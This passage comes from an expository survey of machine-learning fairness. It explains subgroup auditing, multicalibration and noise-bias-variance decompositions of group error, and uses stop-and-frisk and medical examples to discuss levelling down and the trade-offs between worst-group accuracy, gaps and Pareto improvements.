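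The students also disagreed with each other. Three students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of those slices, each student gave a different description.

This check may make a wrong description look better than it is, because the matching photographs seem to have come from the same collection that the algorithms had searched, and some may also have been in the slice. Johnson and colleagues also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, so the study provides little evidence about very rare groups, which are often the ones most in need of discovery. A slice is a hypothesis, and for larger groups the way to test it is to measure accuracy on new examples that fit the description, chosen without looking at the model's predictions.

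### Searching every combination of attributes

If the data record people's attributes, an auditor can search for failures among all the groups those attributes define. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show why checking one attribute at a time isn't enough. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier wrongly flags every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. Its false positive rate is 50% for each race and each gender, but 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for the other two groups.

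This can happen unintentionally. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in experiments published in 2019, common methods for making classifiers fairer often met their targets for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of them.

Kearns and colleagues measure a violation by multiplying the size of a group by how far its false positive rate is from the overall rate:

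$$P(g(x) = 1,\, y = 0) \times |\text{FP} - \text{FP}_g| \leq \gamma$$

Here $g(x) = 1$ means a person is in group *g*, and $y = 0$ means the correct label is negative. FP is the overall false positive rate, and $\text{FP}_g$ is the false positive rate in group *g*. The classifier passes if the inequality holds for every group on the list.

Multiplying by size makes it possible to check a huge number of groups with a reasonable amount of data, because a noisy estimate for a tiny group hardly affects the product. With *d* yes-or-no attributes there are on the order of $2^d$ groups, but the data needed grow only in proportion to *d*. Going from 9 attributes to 18 raises $2^d$ from 512 to 262,144 but only doubles the data needed. More generally, the data needed grow with the VC dimension of the list of groups, a measure of how many different ways the list can divide a set of people.

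Small groups, however, get weak protection. With γ = 0.005, if negative examples from a group make up half of the data, its false positive rate can differ from the overall rate by at most one point. If they make up 1%, the difference can reach 50 points. This brings back much of the problem with average accuracy, although an auditor with enough data can choose a smaller γ.

Computation is the harder obstacle, because checking 262,144 groups one by one is slow and some lists of groups are infinite. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to a standard learning problem. The auditor takes the people whose correct label is negative and trains a second classifier to predict from their attributes which of them the first classifier wrongly flagged. If the second classifier is more accurate than always guessing the same answer, either the people it picks out or the rest have an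 unusual false positive rate.

In the worst case, this learning problem has no efficient solution, even for groups defined by simple combinations such as "female and over 60 and disabled". But ordinary learning algorithms often do well on problems that are intractable in theory, and they can serve as auditors. If such an auditor finds nothing, it may still have missed a failing group.

To correct a classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which an auditor looks for the group with the largest violation and a learner adjusts the classifier to reduce it. With perfect solvers for both sides, one version provably reaches the most accurate mixture of classifiers that satisfies the limit. They ran a simpler version on a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes and infinitely many groups. The simpler version approximately equalized false positive rates while keeping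 useful accuracy. Satisfying the limit doesn't guarantee useful accuracy, because a classifier that gives everyone the same label also satisfies it.

All of this depends on the attributes being recorded in the data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that in medical imaging, the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the information developers have. It proposes CAPRA, a method for finding subgroups when that information is incomplete or missing.

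### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, independently developed a related method for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% repay. A model can be calibrated for a whole community even if it gives every member the same average score, which hurts the members who are very likely to repay.

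Multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated within every group on a long list $\mathcal{C}$. The groups can overlap, and can be any that a simple computation picks out from the data, such as a small decision tree. If $p_i^*$ is person *i*'s true probability and $x_i$ the prediction, then for every group *S* and every predicted value *v*,

$$\big|\, \mathbb{E}_{i \sim S}[\,p_i^* \mid x_i = v\,] - v \,\big| \leq \alpha$$

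with an exception for a small fraction of each group. The method searches for a group and a value that violate this, moves those predictions toward the observed rate, and repeats until it finds no more.

For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of repaying, and 60% of them repay. The model looks well calibrated. But if 200 of the applicants belong to a group that repays 80% of the time, the method raises their predictions to 80%. The other 800 repay 55% of the time, so if they also form a group on the list, the method lowers their predictions to 55%.

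Each correction also makes the model more accurate. It reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by the share of people affected times the square of the change. Here, that reduction is 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 for the first correction and 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002 for the second. Because this distance can't fall below zero, the process must end, and the maximum number of corrections doesn't depend on how many groups are on the list.

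If every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, the number of examples needed is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{5.5}\, \gamma^{1.5}}$$

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number. Halving the permitted error α multiplies it by 45, and halving the minimum group size multiplies it by about 3. The method reuses the same examples to choose each correction, so it could overfit them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add a small amount of noise to its measurements to prevent this.

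Running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A good learning algorithm for the list of groups can speed up the search, as in Kearns and colleagues' audits. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is as hard as that learning problem, so under standard cryptographic assumptions no method can be fast for every list.

Multicalibration doesn't equalize error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecast that predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another. Over ten days, it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated in both. If people treat any chance above 50% as a prediction of rain, the forecast is right 80% of the time in each city. But its false positive rate is 100% in the first city and 0% in the second, which would be a severe violation of Kearns and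 colleagues' criterion.

It doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy either. In a third city where it rained on a random half of days, a forecast of 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated but no better than a coin flip at predicting rain. No correction could improve the forecast without new information about the weather.

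## Why groups differ in accuracy and what raising the lowest costs

The forecast for the third city couldn't improve because the forecaster had no useful information about the weather there. A classifier can be inaccurate on a group for the same reason. Other possible causes are too few training examples from the group, reliance on a spurious correlation, a type of model that doesn't suit the group, and wrong labels. Each cause needs a different remedy, and group DRO addresses only some of the causes.

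### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's expected error into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random training set of the same size.

- **Noise** is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available inputs.
- **Bias** is the error that arises when the typical prediction, the one most of these models make, differs from the best possible one.
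- **Variance** is the error that arises when individual models depart from the typical prediction.

For group *g*, the expected error is

$$\text{Err}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

With squared error, the three terms simply add up. With classification errors, the noise and variance terms include weights, which can be negative.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict infection from a patient's temperature. Among older patients with a temperature of 37.6°C, 80% are infected. The best prediction for them is "infected", and its 20% error rate is the noise. If only 75% of training sets produce a model that predicts "infected", the expected error is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. The extra 15 points come from variance, and more training data could remove them.

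Now suppose that 90% of training sets produce a model that predicts "not infected", because the model uses one threshold for all ages and most patients are young. The expected error is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, mostly from bias. More data of the same kind would make the models more consistent, which could raise the error to 80%.

The table shows how each of the five causes could arise in this example.

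| Cause | How it could affect older patients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | The training set has only 20 older patients, so the predictions depend on which 20 | Records of more older patients |
| Unsuitable model | The model has a single threshold for all ages | A model that can use age |
| Spurious correlation | Most infected patients in the training set were on one ward, so the model relies on the ward | An objective that gives more weight to patients who break this pattern, such as group DRO |
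| Less informative inputs | Some older patients have an infection without a fever | A blood test |
| Wrong labels | Doctors overlooked infections in older patients | New labels from laboratory tests |

Having too few examples mainly causes variance, and uninformative inputs cause noise. A spurious correlation appears as bias if models trained on different samples with the same skew make the same mistakes. A more flexible model therefore isn't always the right way to reduce bias.

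Systematically wrong labels are the hardest to detect, and Chen and colleagues leave them out of their analysis. Suppose 20 of 100 older patients have an infection, but doctors record only 10 of them. A model that reproduces the records perfectly misses half of the infections but has a measured accuracy of 100%, while a model that finds all 20 with no false alarms has a measured accuracy of 90%. Ranking the models by worst-group accuracy would therefore favour the first, although the second is better.

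Groups can have different errors even when labels are accurate and inputs are equally noisy. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that measurement error flattens the line that a regression fits. This pulls predictions toward the population average, which affects groups far from that average most. Suppose the outcome equals a quantity that averages 0 in 90% of people and 4 in the other 10%, with a variance of 1 in each group. If the model's input is this quantity plus noise with variance 1, its predictions are on average about 0.1 too high for the majority and 1.0 too low for the minority. More precise measurements would reduce both errors.

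### Finding the cause

Variance shrinks as the training set grows, but noise doesn't. Chen and colleagues therefore train on subsets of different sizes and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{Err}_g(n_g) = \alpha_g\, n_g^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, and $\delta_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose two groups each have 100 training examples and 30% error. The fitted curve for error with $n$ training examples is $0.10 + 2/\sqrt{n}$ for the first group and $0.28 + 0.2/\sqrt{n}$ for the second. With 400 examples each, their error rates would be 20% and 29%. With 10,000 each, they would be 12% and 28.2%, so more data would greatly reduce the first group's error but barely change the second's.

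The remaining error $\delta_g$ can include both bias and noise. If a different model or training objective lowers it, at least part of it was bias. If nothing lowers it, the cause is probably noise, but the developer can't be sure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias are both defined relative to the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown.

Chen and colleagues' three case studies point to different remedies. The first uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, so part of it came from a lack of data. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women. But for this error, the fitted curves imply that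 a gap of about 8 points would remain even with unlimited data.

Men had the higher overall error although they made up 67% of the records. One method estimated the lowest achievable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. A lower error for women is plausible because only about 10% of them earned more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for every woman would be right about 90% of the time.

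The gap between women and men in missed high earners was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that dividing this broad category into more specific jobs could help. Adding that detail might cost far less than collecting thousands of extra records.

The second case study predicts deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those whose ethnicity was listed as "other". The learning curves suggested that more notes wouldn't help, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The range is uncertain, because the dataset has only 832 Hispanic patients, and few of them can have had cancer.

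The third predicts star ratings from the text of book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and gradually raised the number for women's books to match. The error for women's books fell well below that for men's. The added reviews evidently helped, but the long-run forecast is less convincing, because the fitted curves put the remaining error at about 0.001 for both groups. That would mean a review's text almost perfectly determines its rating.

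### The New York stop-and-frisk records

Under New York's stop-and-frisk policy, police could stop and question people in public and sometimes search them. According to *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. Officers had to file a report on each stop, giving reasons such as "furtive movement".

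For WILDS, Koh and colleagues used records of these stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance varied widely by race and location, and was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. They then trained models only on the race groups or locations with the worst results, but the disparities didn't shrink.

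A shortage of examples relative to other groups can't explain this result. Nor can competition with other groups during training, because the specialized models had no other groups to fit. Upweighting or group DRO would therefore be unlikely to help.

Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, Black people were one-fifth as likely as white people to have one. If officers stopped Black people on weaker grounds, the reasons they recorded would be less useful for predicting who was armed.

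This explanation fits the evidence, but training on each group separately doesn't prove it, because the type of model might have suited those groups badly. A lower rate of weapons would also reduce some performance measures on its own. If a model finds half of the weapons and wrongly flags 5% of unarmed people, its precision is 34% when 5% of those stopped are armed, but only 9% when 1% are.

In a genomics dataset that WILDS also left out, separate training did help. The task was to predict where a protein binds to DNA in different cell types. For a protein called JUND, average precision, which measures how well a model ranks true binding sites above other locations, was 54.1 when models learned several cell types together and 62.4 when each model learned only one. Koh and colleagues concluded that either the model wasn't flexible enough to cover all the cell types or the inputs lacked necessary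 information. For another protein, MAX, separate training made almost no difference.

For stop-and-frisk, better inputs would require police to change how they choose whom to stop. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy, including any version "improved" by machine learning, and argue that such large inequities need more than algorithmic fixes.

### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

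A performance gap can also exist when the data are good and the model is as accurate as possible. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that equal performance is therefore an unreliable measure of fairness. They reason that a model's average performance depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, which often differs between groups with different living conditions and access to care.

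Suppose that in every group, 5% of people with normal blood pressure and 60% of people with high blood pressure have a certain disease. With no other information, the most accurate model predicts the disease only for people with high blood pressure. It is wrong for 5% of people with normal blood pressure and 40% of those with high blood pressure. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B have high blood pressure, the model is wrong for 8.5% of group A and 22.5% of group B.

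| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of disease cases found | 57% | 92% |

The model treats people with the same blood pressure identically, and no other model could have a lower error rate in either group. Group B has the higher error rate, but the model misses more of group A's cases. To equalize the error rates without new information, a developer would have to add mistakes in group A. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can have equal expected errors on both without new information or added bias or variance.

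Pfohl and colleagues analyse six ways groups can differ, such as in their inputs, how common the outcome is, or how the outcome relates to the inputs. In each case, the best possible model's average performance may differ between groups, even if it can use group membership. Its predictions will still be calibrated in every group if it uses group membership wherever this adds information.

They suggest a controlled comparison. An evaluator chooses a variable *V*, such as blood pressure, and asks how the model would perform on the whole population if *V* had the same distribution as in group *g*:

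$$T_g = \mathbb{E}[m \mid g] - \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P_g}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[m \mid V]\,\big]$$

Here $m$ is the model's performance on one example. In the blood pressure case, $T_g$ is zero for both groups, so differences in blood pressure explain the whole gap.

A $T_g$ of zero doesn't show that the model is good, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guessed at random for everyone with high blood pressure would have 50% error on those patients in both groups, and $T_g$ would still be zero. The comparison can explain why a group has a lower score, but it doesn't show that the score is as high as it could be.

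They also tested the method on Californian census data from 2013 to 2018. In predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs helped only a little. In predicting who had public health insurance, such differences generally didn't explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

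The argument depends on three premises, and each can fail in practice.

**The data represent the population.** Police records include only people whom officers chose to stop. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations of such selection, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. Two people with the same true risk of 50%, one from each group, then appear to have risks of 38% and 24%. A model can predict the recorded outcomes well for both groups and still underestimate the risk much more in one of them. No comparison within the recorded data would reveal this to someone who didn't know how the selection worked.

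Pfohl and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that more accurate prediction serves fairness when people at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone. The assumption is much less plausible when help is scarce or when the prediction leads to punishment.

A model does not always fit each group as well as it could. The large version of Whisper made more errors than the medium version on the same recordings of speakers with an Indian accent, so some of its errors on that group were avoidable.

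"As well as possible" also means only as well as the chosen inputs allow. If a better test for the disease exists, a hospital can't defend group B's higher error rate by showing that its model makes the best use of blood pressure. Pfohl and colleagues' argument therefore undermines the inference that a model is unfair because its performance differs between groups, but it gives no reason to stop measuring performance by group. They recommend using controlled comparisons alongside the ordinary ones.

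### Levelling down

A developer can equalize performance between groups by making the better-performing group's results worse, which philosophers call levelling down. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found cases in which fairness methods made results worse for both groups.

They trained classifiers to recognize 13 attributes in CelebA, such as glasses and smiling, and compared results for people labelled male and everyone else. They tested fairness methods meant to reduce the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The table compares four of these methods with ordinary training, using results averaged over the attributes. The baselines for ordinary training differ because some methods used different networks or training setups.

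| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Lower true positive rate | Lower group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairMixup | 8.0 → 3.6 points | 72.9% → 44.3% | 91.4% → 86.4% |
| Penalty on the gap | 12.5 → 3.8 points | 61.3% → 52.3% | 90.1% → 87.9% |
| Reweighting | 15.2 → 7.7 points | 57.1% → 59.7% | 89.5% → 89.1% |
| Domain-independent training | 15.2 → 9.6 points | 57.1% → 66.1% | 89.5% → 88.9% |

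FairMixup, which blends examples from the two groups, more than halved the gap. But the true positive rate fell from 80.9% to 47.9% for the better group and by nearly 29 points for the other, losses that the gap alone doesn't show.

All seven existing methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested lowered the accuracy of the less accurate group, although some of the decreases were under half a point. The true positive rates are more mixed than their general conclusion suggests. Reweighting raised the lower rate by 2.7 points, and domain-independent training, which gives each group its own final classifier, raised it by 9. But both methods also added enough false alarms to reduce accuracy.

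Zietlow and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the networks. A network that fits every training image has no gap on the training set, so a penalty on that gap can't improve its accuracy on new images. But there are many ways to make the network worse, and some of them close the gap. A classifier that guesses at random or always gives the same answer has the same true positive rate for every group.

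Smaller models can level down for a different reason. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes leveling down to enforcing equality while otherwise maximizing accuracy, because lowering the better group's performance is often the easiest way to meet the requirement. If the worse group already has the highest accuracy its inputs allow, lowering the better group's accuracy is the only way to make the two equal. The paper notes two broad exceptions, which occur when the procedure for choosing a model fails and when the model isn't flexible enough to treat the groups differently.

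Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the error of the worst group instead of the gap, and collecting more data on that group. As a substitute for new data, they tested using an image generator to blend similar training photographs. With 160,000 training images and groups defined by both gender and label, adding blends for whichever group was doing worst raised the lowest group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Adding blends evenly across the groups left both figures almost unchanged.

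### Which goal to choose

Raising the lowest group accuracy is a different goal from closing the gap between groups. Suppose 80% of people belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a developer can replace the current model with any of three others.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 25 points |
| First alternative | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 0 points |
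| Second alternative | 90% | 76% | 87.2% | 14 points |
| Third alternative | 97% | 71% | 91.8% | 26 points |

Minimizing the gap selects the first alternative, which helps no group. Maximizing the lowest group accuracy selects the second. The third widens the gap, but it has the highest average and is the only Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off.

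The case for the minimum is that people in group B get only the model's accuracy for group B. Better results for others don't compensate them, and they don't deserve worse service because their group is small. Sagawa and colleagues showed that the minimum also limits how far average accuracy can fall if the mix of groups changes. Unlike the gap, the minimum never improves just because another group does worse. It also gives developers a practical rule, endorsed by Zietlow and colleagues, of deploying a model only if the worst group's error is low enough.

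The minimum is 70% for both the current model and the first alternative, so it gives no reason to avoid levelling down. Comparing the next-lowest group whenever there is a tie would fix this. A more serious problem is that the minimum sets no limit on how much accuracy other groups may lose. It would favour a model that raised group B's accuracy by a tenth of a point and lowered group A's by 20 points. Such poor trades are especially likely if group B's errors are mostly noise, a problem that minimax regret tries to solve. Yang and colleagues also found that a higher minimum can come with lower precision.

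Requiring a Pareto improvement rules out such trades. This requirement is most appealing in medicine, where a patient could reasonably object if a hospital accepted a less accurate diagnosis only to improve a statistic. Chen and colleagues argue that in decisions of this kind, fairness should often be pursued by investing in data and better measurements instead of by sacrificing accuracy. Such investment can help every group, so accepting a trade may be premature if the errors come from too few examples or missing inputs.

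With fixed data, however, it may be impossible to improve one group's results without worsening another's, or it may be possible on only one measure. When Zietlow and colleagues added blended photographs evenly, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points for both gender groups, but the lower of the two groups' true positive rates fell from 61.3% to 58.3%.

The Pareto rule also favours whichever model came first. It rules out switching from the current model to the second alternative, because group A would lose 5 points, and switching back, because group B would lose 6. This holds even if the current model exists only because somebody minimized average loss without checking group B.
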